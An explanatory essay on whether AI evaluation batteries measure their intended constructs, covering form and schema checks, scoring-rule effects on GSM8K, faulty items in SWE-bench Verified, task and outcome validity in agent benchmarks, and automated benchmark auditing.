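# How to tell whether an evaluation battery measures what it is meant to measure

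## Batteries, constructs and two different questions

An evaluation battery is a set of tests given together, whose scores people interpret, singly or combined, as a measure of one or more attributes of the test taker. The term comes from educational and psychological testing, and the *Assessment Glossary* of the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) defines it similarly. In artificial intelligence, the test takers are models, the tests are mostly called benchmarks, and the attributes range from reasoning and coding skill to honesty and fairness. Evaluators can't observe these attributes directly, so they must infer them from answers and scores. That inference needs more support than the fact that the tests were complete and ran without error.

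A battery can be as small as one benchmark, and GSM8K (Grade School Math 8K) is a convenient example. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, by Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2021), introduced it as a set of about 8,500 word problems written by people. About 7,500 are for training models, and the other 1,319, which the paper rounds to 1,000, are for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic, and a bright middle school student should be able to solve them all. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, so each person gets 6.

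*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, uses GSM8K to distinguish three things the word "benchmark" covers. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is giving short answers to grade-school word problems, and the metric is exact match between the model's answer and the stored one.

An *item* is a problem with its answer key. The *scorer* is the rule, program or judge that turns a response into a score. GSM8K's scorer compares the final number in the model's response with the key and ignores the working. The *harness* is the software that loads the items, prompts the model and passes its responses to the scorer. Psychometricians (specialists in measuring mental attributes) use the term *construct* for what Bean and colleagues call the phenomenon, which is the unobservable attribute that the battery's designers want to measure.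 A *score interpretation* is a claim about the construct based on the score. AI developers have their own names for most of these things. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls an item a "task", a scorer a "grader" and a battery an "evaluation suite".

The scorer can change a result substantially. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compares three rules for finding the answer in the same set of GSM8K outputs. A strict rule, which accepts only a number after a special marker, marked 1,159 answers correct. A rule that takes the last number in the response marked 1,192 correct. A looser set of patterns marked only 720 correct, because it sometimes took a number from the middle of the working.

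### From a count to a claim

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, starts from a model that answers 430 of 500 questions correctly, or 86 percent. If the 500 are a random draw from a large pool of similar questions, the usual 95 percent margin of error is about 3 points either way. With 5,000 questions, it would be about 1 point. Concluding from the score that the model "reasons well" means claiming that its performance carries over to questions in other wordings and formats, and to the situations in which people will use it. A smaller margin of error doesn't show whether it does.

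The step needs its own evidence because a right or wrong answer can have more than one cause. Cobbe and colleagues say the main difficulty of GSM8K is a mixture of reading the question properly and reasoning through the steps, but calculation errors were also common enough that they trained their models to use a calculator. Some solutions reach the correct number through flawed reasoning, and a scorer that checks only the number counts them as correct. A model may also have memorized the answer. Bean and colleagues point to marked drops in performance on new problems of the same kind, which they read as a likely sign of contamination, meaning that test items or close variants of them were in the training data.

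However, some evidence suggests that the problems do call for several steps. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a model with 6 billion parameters to give the final answer directly, without intermediate steps, its score fell from 20.6 to 5.2 percent. This result doesn't establish whether the steps amount to reasoning or to the recall of a familiar solution pattern.

Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school maths questions, but they ask for greater clarity when the interpretation extends to "logical reasoning". Both claims rest on the same items and scores, but the wider one needs more evidence. This is why NCME treats validity as a property of a specific interpretation of scores for a given use, rather than of the test itself. Theorists still disagree about what validity is.

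### Is it well formed, and do its scores reflect the construct?

Two questions about a battery therefore need separate answers: whether it is well formed, and whether its scores reflect the construct. Form checks answer the first by confirming that the files open, every record has a question and a key, the identifiers are unique and all the items ran. An engineer can run them without knowing what the battery is for. Answering the second question requires first saying what the construct is. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, similarly divide the faults they found in their own software for auditing benchmarks, though they note that the classes overlap. A competent engineering review should catch some of the faults "without knowing what the benchmark is for". To catch others, such as a scorer that departs from the benchmark's intended method, the reviewer has to reason about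 the construct.

A battery can fail on form alone. If 16 of 500 items are deleted at random from a benchmark whose scores track its construct well, the benchmark will rightly fail a completeness check. But the other 484 items still measure what they measured before, and however the model would have done on the missing 16, its success rate on the 484 is within 3.2 percentage points of its rate on all 500. Shortfalls of this size occur in practice. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software issues from 12 open-source Python projects, but Epoch AI runs only the 484 it has validated on its own infrastructure, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

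The opposite failure is harder to notice. Stanford AIMS Lab imagines a coding benchmark that has very stable scores and passes every internal consistency check. But its items come from a popular programming-tutorial site, and the top models are exactly those with the site in their training data, so the scores reflect memorisation.

That case is invented, but *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026) documents a milder one. The paper uses GSM8K to compare ways of compressing the working memory that a model keeps while it generates text. A recheck of file hashes, completeness and unique identifiers found no discrepancies, and every stored verdict across 6,714 responses was reproduced. Under the strict scoring rule, one compression method, K4V2, still appeared more accurate than its rival. Under a rule that takes the last number as the answer, the two methods got 816 and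 818 test problems right and tied on the training problems. The strict rule had failed to find an answer in 227 of K4V2's test responses and 256 of its rival's, so at least part of K4V2's apparent lead in mathematics was a difference in phrasing.

The correctness of the items and the scorer falls between form and construct, and it needs to be checked separately. One of the three sample problems in Cobbe and colleagues' paper shows why. Tina buys three 12-packs of soda for a party of six. Three people drink 3 each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5. That makes 22 sodas drunk and 14 left over, but the printed solution adds a stray 3 and arrives at 11. The record has a question, a worked solution and a numerical answer, so it would pass a schema check, and a model that answers 14 would lose the point. Other problems have faults too. *KisMATH* (2025), a study of mathematical reasoning in language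 models, found 11 wrong keys and 9 ambiguous questions among 1,000 problems drawn at random from the GSM8K test set. The study found them by examining cases where OpenAI's o3 model disagreed with the key, so it would have missed any error that o3 shared with the key.

### Too little of the construct, or too much of something else

The US National Academies name two major threats to interpreting scores as a measure of a construct, both of which can affect a single benchmark. *Construct underrepresentation* means the battery leaves out important parts of the construct. *Construct-irrelevant variance* means scores differ because of something other than the construct.

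GSM8K underrepresents reasoning if "reasoning" includes causal, analogical or spatial reasoning, since all its items are arithmetic word problems. Similarly, SWE-bench Verified covers only part of the construct if the construct is "writes changes that a project can use". A model's code change passes if it makes the failing tests succeed and breaks none of the others. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had four developers who maintain three of the benchmark's projects review 296 AI-written changes, according to The Decoder. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted into the project, even after METR adjusted for noise in the maintainers' decisions.

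METR interprets the result cautiously because the agents dated from mid-2024 to the second half of 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their work after feedback. The result is therefore evidence against a naive reading of the score, but METR does not present it as a fundamental limit on what the agents could do.

Output format is the clearest example of construct-irrelevant variance. *zip2zip++* (2026), which presents a method for compressing a model's text as it runs, reports GSM8K results for the small model Phi-3.5-mini under two scoring rules. The uncompressed model scores 37 percent under a strict rule that requires the exact answer template and 75 percent under a flexible one. The choice of rule also changes how much compression appears to lower the score: by two fifths under the strict rule (from 37 to 22) and by about a tenth under the flexible one (from 75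 to 68).

Using a flexible extraction rule doesn't by itself prevent scoring errors. *vSkipper* (2026), on a technique for skipping some of a model's layers to save computation, describes a modified model that scored 5.5 points lower than the original under the lm-eval harness's flexible extraction rule and 5.3 points higher under its strict matching rule. The modified model sometimes added a line giving its confidence after the answer, and the flexible rule took the 95 from "Confidence: 95%" as the answer. The original model tended to omit the marker the strict rule looks for or to put a dollar sign before the number, and the strict rule rejected those answers.

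Stanford AIMS Lab puts the mechanism into an equation. For one model and one item,

Y = λθ + γN + z

Y is the score, θ is the model's standing on the construct, and N is its standing on some nuisance factor, such as skill at reproducing a template. The weights λ and γ give the item's sensitivity to each, and z is whatever is peculiar to that item. Over many items the z terms tend to cancel, but the γN terms remain because the same nuisance factor shifts the scores in the same direction. Lengthening a benchmark that has a template problem therefore gives a more precise measurement of the wrong mixture of construct and nuisance. Which factor counts as the nuisance depends on the construct. For someone testing whether a model follows formatting instructions, a missing template is the relevant error and arithmetic skill is the nuisance.

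### Why psychologists got there first

A tape measure can be checked against a more accurate one, but there is no comparable standard for personality tests, which psychologists were giving in large numbers by the middle of the twentieth century. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) set out how to validate a test when the attribute is not "operationally defined" and no outside criterion is fully adequate. They imagine a test that correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The correlation needs no interpretation if the test is used only to predict sweating. If someone offers it as evidence that the test measures proneness to anxiety, further studies have to rule out other explanations, such as that the test measures academic ambition. The idea of construct validity grew out of an American Psychological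 Association committee on test standards that Cronbach chaired from 1950 to 1954. Kindel (2022) reconstructs this history in *Much Ado about Test Standards in Postwar US Psychology*.

AI research could do without all this while benchmark scores were taken to mean little more than what the benchmarks measured, such as how well a model recognised handwritten digits. Bean, Hafner and colleagues observe in *When high scores don't mean high intelligence* that the field has since moved on to attributes such as "reasoning" and "harmlessness". People also now act on the results. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported OpenAI's confirmation in September 2026 that it would not release its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Such a bar protects people only if the scores behind it rise and fall with the model's safety.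 Governments have an interest too. Li and colleagues cite the EU's binding AI Act, the voluntary risk framework of the US standards institute NIST, and a Chinese national standard. None of them prescribes a particular academic benchmark, but all call for documented evidence of what the evaluators measured, how, and with what uncertainty. File hashes and completeness logs are the easiest part of that evidence to supply.

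## What format, schema and completeness checks can and cannot show

Most form checks compare a battery's records with a *schema*, a machine-readable list of a record's required and optional fields and the type of value each one takes. A program called a validator does this in seconds and gives the same result every time. The table lists the usual checks, with a fault that each one can miss.

| Check | What a pass establishes | A fault that can remain |
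|---|---|---|
| Parsing | The files open in their declared format, such as JSON or CSV | The questions make no sense |
| Types and allowed values | Scores are numbers, and each key is one of the listed options | The key is the wrong option |
| Unique identifiers | No two records share an ID | The same question appears under two IDs |
| Completeness | Every item has a response and every planned run finished | Some of the responses are empty |
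| Category quotas | Each label occurs the planned number of times | The labels are on the wrong items |
| Response parsing | The scorer found an answer in every response | It took the wrong number as the answer |
| Checksums | The file matches the one whose hash the publisher recorded | The publisher's file was faulty |
| Documentation | The required fields have text in them | The text is vague or false |

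How much a passed check shows depends on how strict the check is. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026), a standard for describing machine-learning datasets, has a field for a file's SHA-256 hash, a 64-character fingerprint of the file's contents. In the specification's opening example, the value in this field has only 32 characters. It would pass a check that the value is text but fail a check that it has 64 characters.

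Completeness checks can miss absent data because software often fills gaps before the check runs. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents a common schema for AI evaluation results and programs that convert existing logs into it. When a log from the lm-eval harness has no numeric score for a response, the converter enters 0.0 and marks the response incorrect. A validator run afterwards finds a number in every score field, although some of the zeros may stand for missing data.

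### What current standards require

Croissant is a format for dataset descriptions. Version 1.1, which MLCommons published in January 2026, requires a name, a description, a licence, a web address, a creator, a publication date and a list of the dataset's files, along with a few technical declarations. Identifiers must be unique within the dataset, and the specification strongly recommends checksums for versioned datasets. According to *Croissant Baker* (2026), which presents a tool for generating this metadata, the practical benefit is that other people can load the dataset without writing special code. In announcing version 1.1, MLCommons (2026) emphasised machine-readable records of where data came from and what users may do with it. A benchmark's authors might use the description to explain what the benchmark measures, but the specification only requires the description to be text.

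The Every Eval Ever schema covers results instead of datasets. In version 0.2.2, a record must identify the run, the model, the evaluation software and the source of the result. Each score must include the name of the evaluation, the source of the data and an explanation of how to read the metric, such as whether a lower score is better. The validator checks required fields, data types, allowed values and consistency between objects. Another tool checks that every file mentioned in a submission is present, and warns about likely duplicates without rejecting them.

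The schema has no top-level field for the construct, and contributors can't add top-level fields. It is permissive about much else because Batzner and colleagues wanted to include results that a stricter standard would have excluded. As a result, some records are incomplete. In their figures, averaged over the repository's 31 reporting formats, the model's name appears in 100 percent of records, a metric identifier in 77 percent, and the temperature setting, which controls how random the model's output is, in 23 percent.

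Two valid records can give different scores for the same model on the same test. Evaluators have reported scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 for LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, because they used different harnesses, and the repository keeps both scores. A single label can also cover different quantities. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. For Llama-2-7B on one standard text, it is 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word, both calculated from the same total error. Either number would pass a type check in a field labelled "perplexity".

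OpenEval, a repository of more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 items, has a more detailed schema. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), the position paper that introduces it, argues that researchers need the items and responses, not just total scores, to assess validity. The schema separates the original question from the prompt the model received, which helps readers find out what a harness changed. But it puts few constraints on the content of items and responses, so that it can hold many kinds of test. Examining that content for evidence about the construct is therefore mostly left to the reader rather than the validator.

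NIST has drafted guidance on public documentation for models and datasets, with lists of fields that "should or could be included". The comment period ran to 16 September 2026, and NIST intends to propose the final draft as a voluntary standard, according to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026). In Europe, Batzner and colleagues read the AI Act as mandating reproducible risk assessments, and they argue that evaluation reports currently lack the standardisation that reproducibility needs. A reproducible assessment can still measure the wrong thing, because a flawed battery can give the same result each time it is run.

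Other guidance also addresses what a benchmark measures. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide in January 2026 that opens with defining objectives and choosing benchmarks. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, the draft asks evaluators to name the construct and say whether the benchmark measures it directly or through a proxy. By contrast, the best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, covers running automated evaluations but excludes building new ones and interpreting results, so an evaluator could follow all of it and still have no evidence about the construct.

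NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), another draft, describes a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's objectives. A commentator in Corporate Compliance Insights sees the order of the stages as a response to a familiar problem in compliance work, where organisations can become "very good at demonstrating that an assessment was completed" without showing that they assessed the right risk.

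### Same form, different construct

The case against reading a pass as evidence about the construct has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The verdict of a form check depends only on a battery's form, meaning its file syntax, field names, value types, identifiers, labels and counts.
2. Two batteries can have the same form and measure different constructs.
3. A form check therefore gives the same verdict on both, and a pass can't show which construct a battery measures.

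Premise 1 is true by definition. A program that reads the questions and judges whether they are about honesty isn't running a form check, even if it is automatic. Its judgements could be wrong, so someone would have to validate it too. The argument also covers any combination of form checks, because they all depend on the same form.

An example is enough to establish premise 2. A hypothetical battery has 200 yes-or-no items meant to measure honesty, in the sense of not asserting what one believes to be false. The items fall into four categories of 50, according to the kind of pressure on the model. In one item, the model plays a salesperson under orders to close a sale, and a customer asks whether a herbal supplement cures diabetes. The designers have already confirmed that the models under test answer "no" without pressure, so a "yes" here is a lie, not a mistake.

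Suppose someone replaces every question with one of general knowledge, such as whether Canberra is the capital of Australia, and updates the keys to match, but leaves the IDs, category labels and field names unchanged. The file still parses, with 200 unique IDs, 50 items in each category, and "yes" or "no" for every key. The scorer can still read models' answers, and the description field still contains the words "a 200-item test of honesty in language models". Every form check in the table passes, provided the new file comes with its own checksum.

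The scores, however, now mean something else. Suppose a large model knows a lot but lies readily under pressure, and a small model is honest but badly informed. The large model might get 60 of the original items right and 190 of the replacements, while the small model might get 180 of the originals and 120 of the replacements. Anyone who used the new battery to choose the more honest model would wrongly choose the large one.

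An auditor could detect the swap by comparing the new file's checksum with the old one's. But correcting a spelling mistake would also change the checksum, so a mismatch shows only that the file has changed. Someone still has to read the items to find out whether the construct has changed too.

The example is extreme, and anyone who read five of the new items would notice the swap. In a subtler version, the designers might keep all the scenes with salespeople and impatient customers but ask about facts that many models don't know. A false answer could then come from dishonesty or from ignorance, but a reader who skimmed the items would probably approve them. To find the fault, a reviewer would have to use the definition of honesty and ask whether each model knew the answer. Auditors can also make such a swap on purpose to see which of their checks detect it.

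### How much a pass is worth

The same-form argument shows that a pass can't settle what a battery measures. It leaves open whether a pass should make anyone somewhat more confident. Bayes' rule gives a way to work this out:

odds of validity after a pass = odds before × P(pass | valid) / P(pass | invalid)

Here "valid" is shorthand for "the scores support the stated interpretation", which is a matter of degree. The fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, which compares how often valid and invalid batteries pass. If they pass equally often, the ratio is 1 and a pass doesn't change the odds that a battery is valid. Nearly all well-formed batteries pass, whether valid or not, so the ratio is close to 1.

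Passing these checks can be indirect evidence that a battery is valid, because careful authors tend to produce both tidy files and good items. This holds when the batteries being compared include badly formed ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 95 percent of valid batteries pass and 80 percent of invalid ones do. The likelihood ratio is 95/80, or about 1.19, so a pass should raise someone's confidence that a battery is valid from 50 percent to about 54 percent. More checks of this kind wouldn't add much, because a battery that has passed one set is likely to pass the next whatever it measures.

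Even this small effect should shrink as well-formed files get easier to produce. *Croissant Baker* generates metadata automatically, partly to help datasets meet the requirements of publishers and reviewers. The converters in Every Eval Ever turn a log into a valid record without any work from the benchmark's author. These tools save work, but they also make a well-formed file weaker evidence of a careful author. Passing the checks also adds little for a reader who can see the author's care directly, for example in a detailed account of how the items were produced.

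To estimate the real ratio, researchers would need a sample of batteries with independent evidence of what they measure, including some that fail form checks. An audit of documentation can't supply that evidence. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Ghaderi (2026) scored papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described their evaluations. Eight papers on benchmarks for AI agents averaged 0.38, and four on older-style static benchmarks averaged 0.66. The higher average doesn't make the static benchmarks more valid. For instance, none of the eight agent papers reported what it cost to run the models, but that omission has no bearing on whether the tasks measure the intended skill. Ghaderi did all the scoring alone in a single pass and doesn't claim that disclosure implies a trustworthy result.

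The exploratory audit of ten models in *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reports developers' disclosures separately from the models' capability and behavioral robustness, instead of combining all three in one safety score.

### What a failure can reveal

A failed check can be much more informative than a pass. In the same invented example, 5 percent of valid batteries fail and 20 percent of invalid ones do. The likelihood ratio for a failure is then 0.25, which would lower someone's confidence that a battery is valid from 50 percent to 20 percent.

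A completeness check can catch some failures without any theory of what the benchmark measures. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, a widely used evaluation framework, and compared the scores item by item with the official records. On a synthetic reasoning benchmark, the official records for the model Pythia contained empty responses, all scored zero. In the rerun, the model produced responses, and its scores were low but not zero. The official zeros were an artefact of how the model had been served and were not evidence about its reasoning. A check for empty responses would have exposed them.

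Another benchmark in the same comparison tests whether models can tell if two product listings refer to the same thing. The official run and the rerun used the same recipe but different items, because a change in the data-processing software had altered the order of the rows. Counting the items wouldn't necessarily have revealed this, but comparing hashes of their content showed that the two runs had no items in common. The researchers therefore didn't treat the scores as comparable.

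Some failures are less serious. On average across formats, only 3 percent of records in the repository state the model's licence, but adding it wouldn't change what any score means. A few randomly missing items also do limited damage, as the 484-item version of SWE-bench Verified illustrates. The most serious failures occur between the question and the score, such as when a prompt never reaches the model, the harness cuts a response short, or a score is attached to the wrong item. Form checks are worth running first because no later analysis of the construct can repair scores that the harness has corrupted.

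### Requiring a definition of the construct

If a schema ignores the construct, the natural remedy is to add a required field for it. NIST asks evaluators for something similar in its draft on automated benchmarks. Such a field is needed because, as NIST also observes, claims about a model's capabilities often don't match what the benchmark measures.

Such a field would be useful because it would commit authors to a definite claim that reviewers could test. If "honesty" is defined as not asserting what one believes to be false, a reviewer can object that a question about Canberra doesn't separate lying from ignorance. Without a definition, the authors could reply that they meant factual accuracy all along.

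A validator can only confirm that the definition field isn't empty. "This battery measures honesty" would pass, and so would a definition copied from another benchmark. Stricter rules, such as a minimum length or a list of approved terms, would still accept a long, irrelevant definition. An excellent definition would also pass, and it would still pass if someone replaced the battery's items with general-knowledge questions.

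The benchmark review by Bean and colleagues found that 78.2 percent of papers defined what they were measuring and so would pass a check for a definition. But only 52.2 percent of those definitions, or about 41 percent of all the papers, were widely agreed. The others concerned attributes with many possible definitions or no clear one, such as harmlessness. A contested definition isn't necessarily bad and may be more precise than an agreed one. Agreement on a definition also doesn't show that the items fit it. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* makes this last point about benchmarks in general, which can leave their constructs unclear "despite explicit metadata or task descriptions".

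### Complete files and complete coverage

The word "complete" can also cause confusion, because it can describe either a file or the coverage of a construct. A file is complete if it contains everything specified in a list, such as 200 items with 50 in each category. Coverage is complete if the list includes every important part of the construct. A program can check the file against the list by counting items, but the count doesn't show whether the list covers the construct.

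The honesty battery could meet all its quotas and still omit an important kind of honesty. If its four categories are all forms of pressure to lie, it never tests whether a model discloses its own mistakes without being asked. Adding 50 more items to each category would not change that.

Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A benchmark could contain every AIME question ever set, with no missing records, and still be a poor measure of how well models handle larger numbers, which are difficult for them. Any benchmark built from the questions that are easiest to get risks this kind of gap. Of the benchmarks in the review, 12.3 percent relied entirely on readily accessible datasets, and another 27.0 percent did so in part.

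Category labels that are too broad also make coverage look better than it is. Arithmetic items alone could fill a quota for "reasoning", and the set would still pass validation. Bean and colleagues found that 61.2 percent of benchmarks define their construct as a combination of several abilities, and they recommend measuring each ability separately.

### When the output format becomes part of the score

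The last form check between question and score applies to the model's output. To score responses automatically, a harness needs to find the answer in each one, and the simplest way is to require a fixed format, such as a number after a special marker or a JSON object with named fields. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1 percent of benchmarks used structured formats like JSON for at least some items, and they warn that these formats can be difficult for models. To score a point, a model then has to both work out the answer and write it in the required format.

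For a scorer that gives no credit without the format, this relation is a simple product:

strict score = share of answers that are right × share of the right answers in the required format

The strict and flexible GSM8K scores in *zip2zip++* (2026) can be used to estimate both factors. The flexible score, which estimates the share of answers that were right, fell from 75 to 68 with compression, or by about a tenth. The strict score divided by the flexible score estimates the share of right answers that were in the required template. That share fell from about 49 percent (37/75) to about 32 percent (22/68), or by about a third.

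The calculation assumes that the flexible rule reliably recognises right answers and accepts everything the strict rule accepts. Neither assumption is certain, since flexible rules sometimes extract the wrong number, as happened in *vSkipper*. The split is therefore an estimate, but the two rules would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion that formatting caused most of the apparent loss.

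Discarding responses that the scorer can't read can distort a model's score, and so can counting them as wrong. Suppose a model answers 200 items, the scorer can read 170 of the responses, and 136 of those are right. The model scores 68 percent if the other 30 count as wrong and 80 percent if the evaluator drops them. Counting them as wrong treats bad formatting as bad reasoning. Dropping them may make the score too high, because the model's formatting may break down most often on the hardest questions, and it also means that different models are scored on slightly different sets of items.

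Sometimes the format is part of the construct. If software will read the model's output and crash on malformed JSON, writing valid JSON is part of the task. Bean and colleagues mention a benchmark of "agentic capabilities" that includes structured output among the abilities it is meant to test.

When the format isn't part of the construct, Bean and colleagues recommend testing the formatting skill on its own and allowing retries. An evaluator could ask the model to put a given number, say 7, into the template. A model that often fails at this will lose points on the main benchmark however good its arithmetic is. Passing doesn't rule out formatting errors on the benchmark, because the model may still forget the template at the end of a long calculation. Retries address this problem more directly. The evaluator returns the response, asks for the same answer in the right format, and separately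 counts the points the model gains.

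## Correct items and correct scoring

An item is *sound* if a competent test taker could solve it as stated and its scorer accepts correct responses and rejects wrong ones. Form checks can't establish this, because someone has to read the question, the key and the scoring rule and work out whether they agree. GSM8K's soda problem, for example, has a well-formed record but a wrong key. A sound item may still be useless for its battery, as a question about the capital of Australia with the right key would be in a test of honesty.

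A scorer can be too strict and reject correct responses, or too lenient and accept wrong ones. In a multiple-choice test, both errors usually come from a wrong answer key. When the response is software or a changed database, many responses can be right, so the scorer is often a program or another model with its own faults.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove unsound items from an older benchmark. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. It had re-examined 138 problems that its o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or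 description of 82 of them (59.4 percent).

The most common fault, found in 35.5 percent of the 138 problems, was a test that required an implementation detail the description didn't state. In a problem from the code checker pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8 percent of the problems, the tests covered more than the description did. For example, a problem from the mathematics library sympy describes one bug, but its tests check the fixes for three.

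OpenAI chose the 138 problems because a model had trouble with them, so the 59.4 percent fault rate among them doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Even if the other 362 problems are all sound, 82 of the 500, or 16.4 percent, are faulty. If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6 percent, and the best models had already reached 80.9 percent.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems of this kind, which OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't explicitly specify, and the model's written reasoning included the software version that had introduced it. Contamination was OpenAI's second reason for dropping the benchmark. It is connected to the first because a test that requires an unstated detail favours models that saw the original fix in training, which makes the item partly a test of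 memory.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents supervised by researchers judged 27.4 percent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks broken, and that human engineers judged 34.1 percent broken. The best pass rate had by then reached 80.3 percent, so a model with that score must have passed some broken tasks. These passes make up at least about 8 percent of the benchmark by the agents' count and 14 percent by the engineers' count. Lenient tests could explain some of them. For 9.4 percent of the tasks, the main problem the engineers chose most often was "low-coverage tests", which let incomplete fixes through.

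### Task validity and outcome validity

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set out two criteria for tests of AI agents. *Task validity* means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the target capability. *Outcome validity* means that the scorer's verdict truly indicates success. Together they form a chain of two equivalences:

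agent has the capability ⇔ agent succeeds at the task ⇔ scorer gives a pass

The first link is task validity and the second is outcome validity. Zhu and colleagues turned the criteria into a checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven of the ten failed on task validity, and also seven of the ten failed on outcome validity.

WebArena, which tests agents on websites, has a lenient scorer. In an example from the blog post *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, an agent had to find how long a route would take. It answered "45 + 8 minutes" and got the point, although the correct answer was 63 minutes. OSWorld, which tests computer use, scored agents too low because its scorer looked for page elements that websites had since changed or removed. This broke 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section and lowered one leading agent's score there by 28 percentage points.

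The best-known case is tau-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer and can change records in a database. In 38 percent of its airline tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. The scorer counts these tasks as successes if the database is unchanged. An agent that does nothing therefore passes all of them and scores 38 percent, higher than the 35 percent scored by an agent built on GPT-4o.

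Which criterion tau-bench violates depends on what counts as success. Zhu and colleagues use it as their example of a task-validity failure, but they also list it under their checks for outcome validity. If success means leaving the booking unchanged, the scoring is correct but the task takes no skill. If success means recognising the rule and refusing, the scoring is wrong because it doesn't check for a refusal.

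### Why "only if" is harder to check

The two halves of task validity need different evidence. The "if" half requires that an agent with the capability can solve the task. It fails when the task is impossible or the instructions omit something essential. Reviewers can look for these faults by trying to solve the task using only the instructions.

The "only if" half requires that an agent without the capability can't solve the task. This is already a claim about the construct, since it rules out every other way of passing, including guessing and remembering a published solution. One counterexample refutes it. The agent that does nothing is an especially clear one, because doing nothing takes no skill at applying airline rules. But a reviewer who tries ten shortcuts and finds that none works hasn't proved the claim, because another shortcut might still work.

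The "if" half and outcome validity therefore fit best under item soundness, while the "only if" half also needs construct evidence. The checklist catches some crude violations of the "only if" half, such as easily guessed answers and test files the agent can read. The term "construct validity" appears only in its reporting section, where developers are asked to specify the capability and argue that the benchmark measures it.

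Both equivalences are also idealised. Capability comes in degrees, and capable agents sometimes make mistakes, so no real item will satisfy "if and only if" exactly.

### Auditing 168 benchmarks automatically

Having five or six engineers read every item is expensive. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, gave the job to AI agents. Their system, Auto Benchmark Audit, works in four steps:

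1. A collector agent downloads the benchmark's code and data. It writes a script that turns each task into a standard record containing the question, the reference answer and the locations of the tests and other files.
2. An auditor agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, opens those files and compares what the question asks for with what the tests require. In static mode it sees only the task. In trajectory mode it also sees logs of models attempting it.
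3. The auditor assigns each problem to a category. *Instruction* problems are missing or misleading information in the question. *Environment* problems are conflicts with the software or files provided, such as a task that requires the program git in a container without it. *Evaluation* problems are wrong keys and tests that are too strict or too lenient.
4. It rates severity from 0 to 2 by imagining that five competent developers receive only the question. A 1 means they could work out what the tests want with some effort. A 2 means that no amount of expertise would make up for what is missing. A task that is clear but very hard gets a 0.

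Each finding cites the relevant files and suggests a fix. An audit costs about $0.60 per task.

In static mode, the auditor found major issues (severity 2) in 25.7 percent of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and only minor ones in another 15.1 percent. The rate of major issues was lowest in mathematics, at 13.2 percent, and highest in safety and alignment, at 42.2 percent. Most of the major issues in mathematics were unclear instructions. In safety, about half of the issues concerned evaluation. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the complicated scoring these tasks need, which often uses another model as judge.

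Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores by 9.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6 percent on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work. The top three systems on SWE-bench Verified kept their places, but one system further down rose eight places and another fell eight. When Wang and colleagues removed only the tasks with major issues, most systems on that benchmark moved by no more than two places. The top 15 started within five points of each other, so small changes could easily reorder them.

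Removing hard tasks raises scores whether or not the tasks are broken, so the higher scores don't show that the auditor was right. In trajectory mode, the auditor might have flagged tasks simply because it saw models fail them. Wang and colleagues tested for this and found that the auditor also flagged many tasks that agents had passed.

### How far to trust the rates

An auditor can raise false alarms, which lower its *precision*, and overlook real faults, which lowers its *recall*. When Wang and colleagues checked 56 major findings by hand, 73 percent were right, or 91 percent counting those partly right. To measure recall, they used faults that other people had already identified. The auditor found 14 of the 21 issues that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had fixed independently, 15 of 24 in a bioinformatics benchmark, and 10 of 12 in another scientific benchmark.

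These figures allow a rough correction:

true rate ≈ flagged rate × precision / recall

Correcting for a precision of 73 percent and the Terminal-Bench recall of 67 percent raises the overall rate from 25.7 to about 28 percent. The other two recall figures give about 30 and 23 percent. False alarms and misses roughly cancel out if these figures hold for the other benchmarks, but that is a large assumption because the recall figures come from three benchmarks and an older model.

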